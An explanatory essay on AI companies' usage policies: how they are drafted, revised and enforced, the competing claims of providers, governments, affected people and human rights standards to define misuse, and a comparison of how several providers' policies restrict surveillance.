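# Who decides what counts as misuse in AI usage policies

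## What a usage policy is and how providers write one

A usage policy is a company's published rules for what customers may and may not do with its AI model. Some companies call it an acceptable use policy. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and many smaller developers have one. A typical policy lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware or running scams, and sets conditions for uses the company considers risky, such as medical advice. A customer who breaks the rules can lose access to the model.

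Misuse here means any use the provider prohibits, even if it is legal where it happens. OpenAI, for instance, forbids customers to use its services for real-money gambling, which is lawful in much of the world. Police forces, election campaigns and intelligence agencies are now customers for AI models, so a private company's list of forbidden uses can determine what a public body is able to do with them. This is why people disagree about who should help write the list.

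### Policy, law, contract and training

A usage policy has legal force because the provider ties it to a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes two main ways to do this. A developer can put the rules in its terms of service, or in the copyright licence that comes with a downloadable model. Meta puts them in the licence for Llama 4, according to a comparison in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). In the same comparison, Alibaba's Qwen models have a usage policy, but the documents that accompany the models do not refer to it, and the models come under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no limits on use.

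Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people using the Claude app, developers building on Claude, businesses that access it through a cloud provider, and end users of other companies' products that use Claude. Formally, the policy binds even someone who uses a shop's Claude-based help chat and has never heard of Anthropic.

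Ordinary users cannot bargain over any of this. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six providers reserved the right to change the terms at any time, giving consumers 30 days to accept or leave. They also made the user solely responsible for keeping the model's output within the provider's norms.

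Legislatures and other public authorities make laws, courts interpret them, and they mostly apply only within the jurisdiction that made them. A provider writes, interprets and applies its own usage policy wherever it sells. Anthropic, for example, counts everyone under 18 as a child regardless of local law. A provider also doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the company's new policy with the one it replaced and finds that Anthropic may now restrict or end access when it suspects a violation, where previously it had to learn of one.

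Still, governments do influence these policies. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power, and Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek had taken their own wording directly from it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies but does not specify what they must restrict.

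Large companies and agencies may also negotiate contracts that permit more than the public policy does, and outsiders generally cannot read these contracts. When OpenAI's latest revision took effect, the company's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) noted that any express permissions in existing agreements would continue to apply. The published policy is best understood as a default that binds everyone who has not negotiated different terms.

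Providers also write rules for the model itself, which Klyman calls model behaviour policies. Anthropic describes the values, knowledge and behaviours it wants Claude to have in Claude's Constitution, and OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Developers train their models to refuse many of the requests that the usage policy forbids, so the two sets of rules overlap, but they do not match exactly. A developer may train a model to be polite without forbidding anyone to write rude text with it, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not in itself mean they have broken the policy. A customer can also break the policy with requests that look innocent. For example, a customer may be tracking the people who wrote a batch of messages, but a request to summarise those messages would not show this.

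### Three kinds of rule, and the red line

Some rules prohibit a use for everyone. For example, the "Universal Usage Standards" section of Anthropic's policy bans using Claude to design or produce biological weapons.

Other rules permit a use under conditions. An employer may have Claude rank job applicants only if a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking reviews it before anyone acts on it, and if the applicants learn that AI played a part.

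Some uses need the provider's approval first. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI bars national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and any approval covers only the partner, use and conditions it has reviewed.

A provider can move an activity from one of these groups to another. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about hiring, housing or creditworthiness. The 2024 rewrite, which Anthropic summarised in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, created a separate group of "high-risk use cases" with their own requirements. Employment, housing and credit are now among 11 areas in which Claude may recommend an outcome as long as a qualified person reviews it. The change is only partial, since the 2023 wording was aimed at automated decisions and a human still has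 to be involved.

A red line is a prohibition that applies to everyone and that its author says it will not trade against benefits or lift for a particular customer. Anthropic's policy has the heading "Universal Usage Standards", but the rest of the document does not fully support reading those standards as red lines. Anthropic presents the policy as a whole as "an optimal balance" between beneficial uses and potential harms, which describes a trade-off. It also reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. The clause does not list any prohibition that such a contract must leave unchanged. The ban on biological weapons would presumably survive any negotiation, and a company can commit itself to firm limits in other documents, but the policy itself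 does not identify which of its prohibitions are firm.

OpenAI comes closer to setting a red line, at least in ruling out special treatment for customers. It also grants case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it does not list. But it says all customers and uses must comply with its requirements on human judgment in high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and with its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight. How much this excludes depends on what OpenAI counts as mass domestic surveillance.

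The distinction between a red line and a rule that a provider can waive for some customers matters because waivers are harder to contest. A provider can rewrite any rule, including a red line, but it repeals a published rule publicly, and people who relied on the rule can object. A waiver is in a contract that only its two parties have read, and the person the rule was meant to protect is usually not one of them. A rule with a few exceptions still stops nearly everyone, but if a provider can exempt a police force from its ban on tracking people, the ban does very little to protect a dissident who fears the police.

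### Who drafts the rules, and from what

Klyman reported in 2024 that developers write these policies "without input from users or external partners". The companies describe the process a little more favorably, but are vague about the drafting. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team monitors use and enforces the policy. The same team may well write the policy too, but the company does not say so, and OpenAI does not identify its drafters either.

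The inputs to a usage policy are better documented. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* gives the company's reasons for a revision it announced in August 2025. Anthropic loosened its rules on political content because users had complained that they were too broad and got in the way of legitimate research and writing. It also cited new risks from Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Computer Use, which lets the model operate a computer. The company had recently published a report on threats it had seen, including the creation of malware. It said it regularly reviewed its policies with the help of policymakers, outside specialists and civil society groups.

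Regulation probably mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. The law firm Baker Donelson observed in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that both companies' 2025 revisions were in line with new American state laws, such as a California statute on AI-generated messages to patients, but this doesn't show that the laws prompted the revisions.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for its October 2026 revision. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the company revises the policy every year in response to its models' capabilities, customer feedback and the misuse it observed over the previous year. That misuse included state media outlets and propaganda offices using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications, but Rijo's comparison found some that go further, including the disappearance of a ban on personalised vote targeting.

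Anthropic also mentions "policy vulnerability testing", in which its Safeguards team works with outside experts on topics the usage policy covers. From the description, this seems to test how well the company's defences work against uses it already forbids, rather than ask the experts what it should forbid.

OpenAI's public changelog has 14 entries, from February 2021 to October 2026, and is the longest such record that either company offers. The first entry clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At that time OpenAI vetted each application individually. It added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, revised its lists of "almost always approved" and disallowed uses that November, and reorganised the whole document around "App Review" in March 2022. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later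 it stopped requiring them to register their applications. Instead, it would look for violations afterwards through automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI merged its use-case and content rules into one document in February 2023 and adopted a single set of policies for all its products in October 2025. The policy again provides for prior approval in its latest revision, dated 21 October 2026 and in force since 20 November, for national security and law enforcement uses and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

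The changelog is a useful history of what OpenAI did, but it includes little about why, and it omits one important change. The entry for January 2024 records an update to make the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service. According to press reports that Klyman cites, OpenAI also deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses that month, which the changelog does not mention.

OpenAI also explains in general terms why it updates the policy. It says that people keep finding new uses and that it adjusts the rules to avoid being too restrictive or to protect users better. Customers can appeal against an enforcement decision and fill in a form to hear about updates. The policy mentions no way to comment on a rule before OpenAI adopts it.

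Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its latest revision and OpenAI gave 30, but the text they published was already final. Consultation means asking people for their views while those views can still change the decision. The companies' public descriptions of the process include no drafts or objections, don't name the people or groups consulted, and don't explain why one suggestion was adopted and another rejected. Much of the feedback they cite comes from users and customers, who have accounts and a reason to write in when they find a rule too strict. A person whom a customer is tracking with the model often has no account or reason to write in, and may not know that the model is involved. Such a person's interests might have reached the drafters through civil society, which Anthropic mentions, but neither company describes any other route. Because Anthropic gives no names, outsiders can't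 check whether that input changed the policy.

### Klyman's count, and the policies since

Klyman's study is still the widest survey of usage policies, although it describes the policies of April 2024, not current ones. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, and identified 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, more than any other. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse, but only nine explicitly restricted political content. Seven mentioned weapons, and seven mentioned surveillance.

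Those low figures do not mean that the remaining developers permitted such uses. Klyman counted a prohibition only where the wording nearly matched the category, and all 30 policies banned illegal content in general terms. More policies named misinformation than the sexual abuse of children (21), which Klyman took as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. Klyman may be right, but the general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material almost everywhere, whereas a developer who wants to prohibit misinformation has to name it.

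*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller comparison of five providers, made in November 2025. All five banned illegal activity, incitement to violence and endangering children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had provisions on weapons, and only they had entries under surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. Anthropic's terms were again the most extensive, with entries in all 15 of the study's categories, against seven for Elon Musk's xAI. However, the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, which gave those two companies an advantage in the count.

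More AI companies have adopted usage policies since 2024. Klyman listed xAI's Grok-1 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL among models released without one, and both companies now have rules of some kind. The largest providers' rules have become more detailed, with more conditions and more ways to get approval in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy banned all law enforcement uses except a short list permitted for American agencies, while the current one describes forbidden activities at length and allows for separate government contracts. Counting prohibitions would now miss much of what determines whether a particular customer may use a model for a particular purpose.

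### Who claims a say

The provider has the simplest claim, because it built the model, wrote the rules and can cut off access. Its staff develop the systems and apply the policy, so they have a stake in whom they end up working for. Customers pay, and companies already cite customers' complaints as a reason for changing the text. The home government, which is the United States for most of the developers Klyman covers, makes the laws the provider must follow and may also be a customer. Host governments, those of the other countries where a provider sells, operates or has users, expect it to obey their laws too. The people a use may harm, such as migrants, journalists or the residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood, often have no contract with anyone involved. International bodies appeal to human rights treaties and to the UN Guiding Principles, a 2011 statement of what states and companies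 owe to people whose human rights may be harmed by business activity.

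## Four claims to the authority to draw the line

All these parties have a stake in the wording of a usage policy. A police chief and a refugee, for example, both have reason to care whether officers may use a model to search asylum files. But having a stake does not give anyone the authority to decide. Anyone who claims that authority has to give other people a reason to accept a decision they would have made differently.

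In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz considered how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He defended the service conception, which holds that an authority is legitimate for a person who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Raz added that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. A pharmacist's instructions about a dose meet both conditions, but the pharmacist's advice on whom to marry fails the second, however wise it is. A body can therefore have this kind of authority on one subject and lack it on another.

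In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, asked whose values AI systems should follow. Gabriel argued that finding the true moral theory would not settle the question, because whoever found it could not count on persuading everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel concluded that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. The paper is about the values of AI systems, but anyone who writes a usage policy faces the same problem, because they also write one set of rules for people who do not share a morality.

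### The provider: nobody has to help with what they think is wrong

The provider's argument has modest premises. People may decline to take part in what they believe is wrong, and they keep that freedom when they form a company. Selling someone a tool while knowing how they will use it is a way of taking part in that use. A company that builds a model may therefore decide which uses it will not sell the model for.

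Two commentators defended Anthropic on roughly these grounds in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for all lawful uses. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, argued that a company may decide which uses it sells its product for. A government that dislikes the terms can buy a different product, but it may not try to destroy the company. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* added that citizens must obey the state's laws, which include freedom of contract and freedom of conscience, but have no further duty to help with something they think is wrong. If a statute compels the company to help, the company should obey or accept the punishment. The post considered the resulting bad publicity a merit of this arrangement, because a government ought to suffer politically for forcing unwilling people to build a surveillance programme.

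Neither defence depends on the company having drawn its lines well. Wittes thought Anthropic's line on mass surveillance was unclear and suggested narrowing it, but still thought the company was entitled to have one.

The problem with this argument is the size of the suppliers. A baker who turns down an order affects one customer, while a few unelected AI companies write rules for millions of people. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decided what people could post. Klonick found something close to a legal system, with detailed rules, people trained to apply them, and regular revision under outside pressure, and concluded that the companies were governing their users with little direct accountability to them. A user who disliked a rule could leave, or could try to get a government, the press or a lobby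 group to pressure the company.

AI providers have begun to describe their work in similar terms. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI expects its decisions on particular government projects to build up into a body of "case law", as in a common law system. It says it will share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to publish them, whereas the losing side in a court case can usually read the precedent used against it.

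The social media users Klonick describes had some leverage, because a company loses money when users leave. People whom a police force tracks with an AI model often lack that leverage because they have no account to close.

Klonick preferred making the private governors more accountable to having the state take over. The platforms had often resisted government demands to remove posts, and private networks that cross borders limit how much any one state can censor. An AI company that refuses to help a censor provides a similar check. To make the platforms more accountable, Klonick suggested measures such as notice, hearings and open rulemaking, or having them register as public benefit corporations, which may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. A year later, in *Facebook v. Sullivan*, Klonick and Kadri (2019) reported that Facebook was creating an Oversight Board, which they hoped would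 give users due process and show how the company made its rules. Changing the corporate form has probably achieved less, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations and that status doesn't give a person under surveillance a vote or a hearing.

### The elected government: those who use force must answer to voters

A state uses surveillance, arrest and armed force on people who cannot opt out. That power needs limits, and whoever sets them must answer to the public. Voters can remove a government and judges can overrule a police force, but the public cannot remove the staff who write a company's usage policy. So elected institutions should set the limits, and a company that adds its own is making a decision that belongs to the public.

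OpenAI accepts most of this. In its principles, it leaves decisions about how governments may use AI to accountable democratic institutions rather than "a small group of private actors", and notes that "OpenAI is not elected". It holds that governments should make the hard trade-offs over force and privacy, as long as they answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. But in the same document, OpenAI keeps its own ban on mass domestic surveillance, regardless of the partner.

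These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI defers to governments on condition that they are accountable, and it argues that mass domestic surveillance undermines accountability. But someone has to judge whether a given government meets that condition, and OpenAI makes that judgment when it chooses its partners.

Another question is why a vote should bind the people who think it went the wrong way. For Raz, a democratic government must earn its authority as any other body does, by helping people act on the reasons they have. Hershovitz argued in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that this test misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Gabriel mentions some of what it may miss. Equal votes treat people as equals, and under majority rule more people live under rules they have endorsed. A vote can also make a principle binding in a way that the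 principle's merit alone does not. A company's rule against profiling could be wiser than the statute on the same subject and would still lack the endorsement of a vote.

Legislatures are slow, however, and majorities can wrong minorities. Wittes knew of no American law against filming car traffic from satellites or aircraft. When people had to watch the footage, the cost of their time limited what a government could learn from it. A model that can analyze all of it removes that limit, though no legislature voted to remove it. Gabriel also denies that "whoever happens to govern a territory" thereby gains the right to decide how AI is used there, and thinks some constraints may be necessary even against practices that most of a society supports.

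The best reply to the worry about majorities comes from democratic theory. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) argues that democracy itself limits what a majority may do, because any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to put genocide or torture to a vote. A law permitting either would be undemocratic even if a parliament passed it by the correct procedure. Goodin thinks human rights are usually best understood as part of the case for democracy rather than as a higher law above it.

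The slowness of legislatures is a reason for a provider to wait until lawmakers have considered the question. OpenAI itself says that some oversight frameworks may have to change before deployment is appropriate. Waiting leaves the decision with lawmakers, because selling sooner can establish a practice before they have examined it.

Given these replies, the argument supports an accountable government that respects the limits Goodin describes. It gives much weaker support to an elected government that its courts can no longer constrain, and none to an unelected government.

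### The people affected: those who bear the costs should share the decision

The idea behind this argument, as Warren (2017) puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, is that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. If people are also equals, so that nobody's costs matter less because someone else is making the decision, then those who bear the costs of a decision should share in making it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle.

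The all-affected principle conflicts with the usual practice of reserving a say for citizens. OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance covers people within the jurisdiction of the government doing the monitoring. A foreigner whom that government monitors abroad is outside the ban and cannot vote the government out. Under the principle, that person has a claim to a say regardless of citizenship.

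Goodin rejected the view of some theorists that history or shared sentiment determines who makes up a democratic people, and that democratic theory begins only once the group exists. If that were true, nobody could have campaigned in the name of democracy for the votes of women, workers, African Americans or Aboriginal Australians.

A harder objection is that the principle seems circular. Who gets a say seems to depend on what is decided, but nothing can be decided until it is settled who gets a say. Suppose a provider is deciding whether police may use its model to identify people in footage of protests. Allowing this would affect the protesters, while forbidding it would affect crime victims whose cases might have gone better with the model's help.

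Goodin's solution, first published in 2007 in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* and restated in 2011, was to give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". This avoids the circularity because the list of voters no longer depends on the result. But almost any decision has some possible outcome that would affect almost anyone, so Goodin ended up with a single worldwide electorate entitled to vote on everything. Goodin considered it harmless to include people with nothing at stake because, if people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and cancel one another out.

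Few people would try to put a usage policy to a worldwide vote, and Goodin acknowledged that the ideal may be politically impossible. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose of working out who belongs in which decision. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) offered a narrower version, in which a state should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and capacity to take.

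Hultin Rosenberg was writing about states, but the narrower version suits a provider quite well. A company deciding on protest footage can foresee, before it chooses, that protesters, police and crime victims all have something at stake. It need not consult people whom only an unlikely rule would affect. People will dispute what was foreseeable, but courts regularly handle such disputes in negligence cases.

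A more practical problem is that people in the affected groups disagree with each other. Some residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood want fewer patrols and others want more, and an organisation that claims to speak for "the community" may represent only some of them. This is a reason to consult several people and organisations and to record where they differ. Electorates and boards of directors also disagree among themselves, so disagreement is a poor reason to leave affected people out.

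People who do not know they are being monitored cannot speak for themselves. Goodin discusses a similar difficulty with children and future generations, for whom others sometimes act as guardians. A guardian must know what is in the person's interest and be willing to act on it even when it conflicts with the guardian's own. It is fair to ask whether any group that a provider invites to speak for dissidents or migrants meets both conditions. Merely consulting such a group would not satisfy the principle, which requires a share in the decision.

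### Human rights standards: some protections bind whoever decides

The argument from human rights sets limits on the decision, whoever makes it, while the other three arguments are about who should make it. It is based on protections that people need wherever they live, such as safety from physical violence. Many moral traditions endorse these protections, each for its own reasons, so applying them does not impose one group's morality on the rest. A provider, a parliament or an assembly of affected people should therefore respect them.

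Gabriel's argument depends heavily on the premise about shared endorsement. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle but not on the reasons for it. For example, one person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because these rights have proved a good way to reduce harm. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and adds that these rights have had some success in restraining state violence.

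But the standards are general, and someone has to interpret them. Gabriel raises several difficulties with this. Rights against interference have wide support but rule out only some actions, while rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of a technology. The UN Guiding Principles are meant to fill this gap for companies. New technologies may also create threats that existing rights do not cover.

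General wording can hide disagreement. Gabriel reports a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Human rights treaties have a stronger claim to authority than these guidelines because states negotiated and ratified them, but a word like "privacy" is no more precise in a treaty than in a corporate code.

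Human rights standards need interpretation, as do terms such as "mass domestic surveillance" in a usage policy or "reasonable" in a statute. But human rights standards at least have interpreters other than the party under scrutiny, including courts and UN committees that have been issuing decisions for decades. A general standard can also settle clear cases without a committee's ruling, such as whether the prohibition of torture covers electric shocks.

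### Refusing to help and ruling others

The argument about suppliers and the objection to it partly concern different acts, refusing to help and ruling. Someone who refuses to help withholds their own labour or property. They need a reason that satisfies them, and everyone else remains free to look for help elsewhere. Someone who rules decides what others may do, including people who disagree and have nowhere else to go. Only ruling raises Raz's problem of subjecting one person's will to another's.

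The provider's argument justifies refusing service. As long as customers have real alternatives, it justifies even eccentric lines, just as a printer may turn away all political leaflets. It cannot justify imposing those lines on people who do not use the provider's products.

The argument from conscience also doesn't cover a decision to help. A provider that exempts a police force from its ban on tracking people is taking part in the tracking, and a right not to take part can hardly justify that. The people the police track have a complaint against the provider that a customer who was refused service lacks. The argument therefore supports only a policy's prohibitions, though providers sometimes defend the whole policy, permissions included, as their own business decision.

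The elected government's argument justifies its authority to make law, within the limits Goodin sets. A legislature may regulate AI companies and sometimes compel them to serve, but that authority does not entitle a government to every supplier's willing cooperation. An agency that cannot get a contract term it wants can go to another seller, or ask the legislature for a statute and defend it in public.

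People harmed by a use of AI have no help to withhold, so the all-affected principle can only support their claim to a say in making the rules. That claim is weak against a small supplier with many competitors. A start-up that declines to work for border police, for example, does not owe the police's supporters a vote. The claim is stronger when customers have fewer alternatives, or when the provider chooses to assist in something that may seriously harm people.

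Human rights standards limit both how a company may refuse work and how a government may rule. A company may turn down a kind of work but may not turn away customers because of their race, and a government may not pass laws that authorize torture. Many policies respect these limits, and the standards do not determine who should choose among them.

### A majority votes to monitor a minority

In a hypothetical country with fair elections, 8% of voters belong to one religious group. After an attack by a member of the group, a referendum authorises the police to use an AI model to analyse every member's messages and movements. The courts find no constitutional obstacle.

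If democracy means only majority rule, the government has all the authority it needs to run the monitoring programme. On Goodin's view it probably does not, although monitoring is a less clear-cut case than genocide. Goodin holds that majorities may not, for example, take away life, liberty or property without due process. Monitoring people who are not individually suspected of anything seems to intrude on liberty in this way, but a defender of the programme would answer that nobody has been locked up.

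The all-affected principle does badly here. Every member of the group had a vote, which satisfied the principle, but the group still lost. Goodin's assumption that people with little at stake will vote at random also fails, because frightened people vote on their fears. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter's interests. If everyone outside the group supported the programme and everyone inside opposed it, each member's vote would have to count for more than 11.5 outsiders' votes to defeat it. That weighting might fairly reflect what each side stands to lose. However, the majority would say that its safety from another attack is also a great deal to have at stake, and someone would have to measure both sides' stakes.

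Human rights standards give the clearest answer. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects privacy and forbids religious discrimination, and a programme that selects people by their faith alone clearly breaches it. The treaty would be hard to interpret only for a narrower programme, such as one aimed at people in contact with a banned organisation, most of whom shared a faith. Gabriel discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which supports the same conclusion. People choosing rules without knowing their own place in society might turn out to belong to the 8%, so they would have good reason to deny the majority this power.

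The provider may refuse to supply the model without overriding the referendum, because the police could still buy or build another. But having the right to refuse does not oblige a company to do so. Another company could accept the contract with a clear conscience, and the minority could not use the argument from conscience to object; they would need to appeal to their rights.

### A dominant provider with abhorrent red lines

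Suppose that one company makes the only models good enough for most work, and that its owners sincerely hold moral views the reader finds abhorrent. They forbid anyone to use the models to help a woman get a divorce. For a reader who doesn't object to that rule, the example could instead be a ban on helping any country defend itself against invasion.

The company's objection is as conscientious here as in cases where readers would applaud it, so anyone who defended a provider's red lines only because they liked them needs a better argument. But customers now have no other provider. Astral Codex Ten's defence of Anthropic relied on the Pentagon being able to turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. Without such alternatives, a provider that refuses a use comes close to deciding for everyone whether it is allowed. Several companies could have the same effect if they all adopted the same red lines, and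 Klonick expected social media rules to become more alike across platforms.

Raz's account helps distinguish the authority the dominant company has from the authority it lacks. Its engineers may know better than anyone whether the model would give a novice real help in making a nerve agent, and other people would do well to defer to them on that. That expertise has no bearing on divorce, which people have strong reason to decide on for themselves in any case.

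The ban on divorce work would violate human rights standards if it denies women help that men receive. Those standards give little basis for objecting to the ban on military work, since refusing to write software for an army does not obviously violate anyone's rights. A worldwide vote of the kind Goodin favours would not guarantee the result the reader wants either.

Elected government is most useful here. A legislature can break up the company, fund a competitor or require it to serve the public on equal terms, as many countries require of railways and electricity suppliers. The same power could force a company to help monitor the 8%. But that monitoring violates the rights of the people monitored, whereas a duty to serve divorcing women violates nobody's rights, except possibly the owners' freedom of conscience. Many countries protect that freedom in medicine by letting a doctor decline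 to perform an abortion, but they require the doctor or the hospital to make sure the patient can find someone else. A law could likewise let the owners stay out of divorce work, provided they license the model to another company that will do it.

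## How policies define prohibited surveillance

Anthropic forbids its customers to track people without their consent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, forbids unlawful tracking (AWS, 2025). Police with a valid warrant who track a suspect without consent would therefore break Anthropic's rule but not AWS's.

Few of the policies Klyman counted in 2024 mentioned surveillance. The providers that now address it disagree about whose permission a customer needs, what counts as monitoring, and whom the ban protects.

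### Rules based on consent, rules based on law

Anthropic's clause is the most detailed. It covers monitoring a person's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether live or through searches of previously collected data. The policy also forbids building or improving tools for these purposes, so a programmer who asks Claude to debug a phone-tracking system for such a use breaks the policy even if Claude never sees a phone record. These rules apply regardless of how many people are tracked or where they live.

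Without exemptions, a ban this wide would apply to a reporter who traced a minister's undisclosed flights, since that is tracking a person without consent. Anthropic exempts journalism, content moderation, authorised security research, legal research by police and courts, and aggregated or anonymised analysis. It also exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. A customer who uses any of these for a prohibited purpose loses the exemption.

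Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a much shorter consent rule, which bars customers from generating or distributing content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". The wording is poor, since content itself rarely tracks anyone, but the intention is clear enough. It is less clear whether the rule covers searching old records. Google may also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, which is how police forces usually justify surveillance.

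The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services bans "ongoing surveillance" and "persistent tracking" of an individual without valid consent. A single search of an archive is arguably neither ongoing nor persistent. Another rule partly fills this gap by forbidding customers to infer sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, with an exception for officials under judicial oversight. Microsoft also applies the code to other companies' models on its cloud (Microsoft, *Summary of Changes*, 2026).

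Amazon and Meta mostly leave it to legislatures to define prohibited surveillance. Meta barred users of its downloadable Llama 3 model from collecting or inferring sensitive information without the "rights and consents" that the law requires. The Llama 4 version, in the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, drops consent from this clause and requires only that users have obtained the right under applicable law. The change may matter little in practice, since users must still get consent wherever the law requires it. But both versions permit a great deal of surveillance in countries with weak privacy law.

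Meta's newer open model has no such clause in its licence. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released the model in August under Apache 2.0, as Alibaba does with Qwen. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which also sets no limits on use. The government guidance for services hosted in China, from which Baidu and DeepSeek took their wording, lists violations of privacy and personal-information rights but not surveillance by the state.

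SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, has no surveillance clause either. It bans violating a person's privacy, stalking, doxing (exposing someone's private details online) and "espionage". It does not define espionage, which could describe much of an intelligence agency's work. A November 2025 policy from the French company Mistral prohibits content that "invades or violates the privacy of others". That policy does not apply to the company's open models, or to products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure, which is probably how a security agency would want to run them.

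### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's usage policy for customers in general forbids attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by aggregating, monitoring or profiling their private or sensitive information "without their authorization". This is close to a consent rule. For the national security and police customers it approves, OpenAI applies a separate set of principles that ban mass domestic surveillance.

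In those principles, OpenAI lists four things it will not support a government doing in its own country: "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring"; inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them; retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights; and fabricating or manipulating evidence.

This definition of mass surveillance does not mention scale, so the ban is wider than its name suggests. Retaliation against one journalist would seem to qualify, and so would one faked document.

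The word "unauthorized" narrows the definition. Under the usage policy, the person whose information is at stake gives the authorisation. OpenAI's principles do not specify who gives it, though the context suggests that the law does. If a parliament let the police read everyone's messages, subject to a few safeguards, the programme might count as authorised and so fall outside the first part of the definition. OpenAI could still call the programme "unconstrained" because the safeguards were too weak, but it sets no minimum for them, so the outcome would depend on its judgment at the time.

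The table compares the texts on five questions. "Not named" means the provider has no specific wording on the point, though a general ban on illegal or harmful use may still apply.

| Provider and text | Does consent matter? | May a customer track one person? | Does it single out biometrics? | Does it cover data already collected? | Does it cover building tools for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
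| OpenAI, usage policy | Yes | No, if it involves private or sensitive information | Yes | Probably, since it covers aggregating and profiling | Not named |
| OpenAI, national security principles | Not named | Yes, within the limits on authorisation, retaliation and sensitive traits | Not named | Yes, it covers analysis | Not named |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly |
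| Google | Yes | No | Yes, where the law requires consent | Unclear | Not named |
| Microsoft | Yes | No, if tracking is persistent | Yes, at length | Partly | Only applications built on its services |
| AWS | Only if the law requires it | Yes, if lawful | Not named | If the analysis is unlawful | Only letting others use its services unlawfully |
| Llama 4 policy | Only if the law requires it | Yes, if lawful | Not named | Yes, if the processing is unlawful | Not named |
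| SpaceXSI | Not named | Not if it is stalking or violates privacy | Not named | Unclear | Only services that encourage breaches of its terms |
| Mistral | Not named | Not if it violates privacy | Not named | Unclear | Not named |
| DeepSeek R1 and Qwen, open licences | No limits | No limits | No limits | No limits | No limits |

The last column separates two activities that are easy to confuse: selling the police a product that runs on a provider's model, and using the model to write the code for a product that runs without it. Amazon's rule against letting others misuse its services covers the first. Anthropic's rule also covers the second, which matters more as models write more software.

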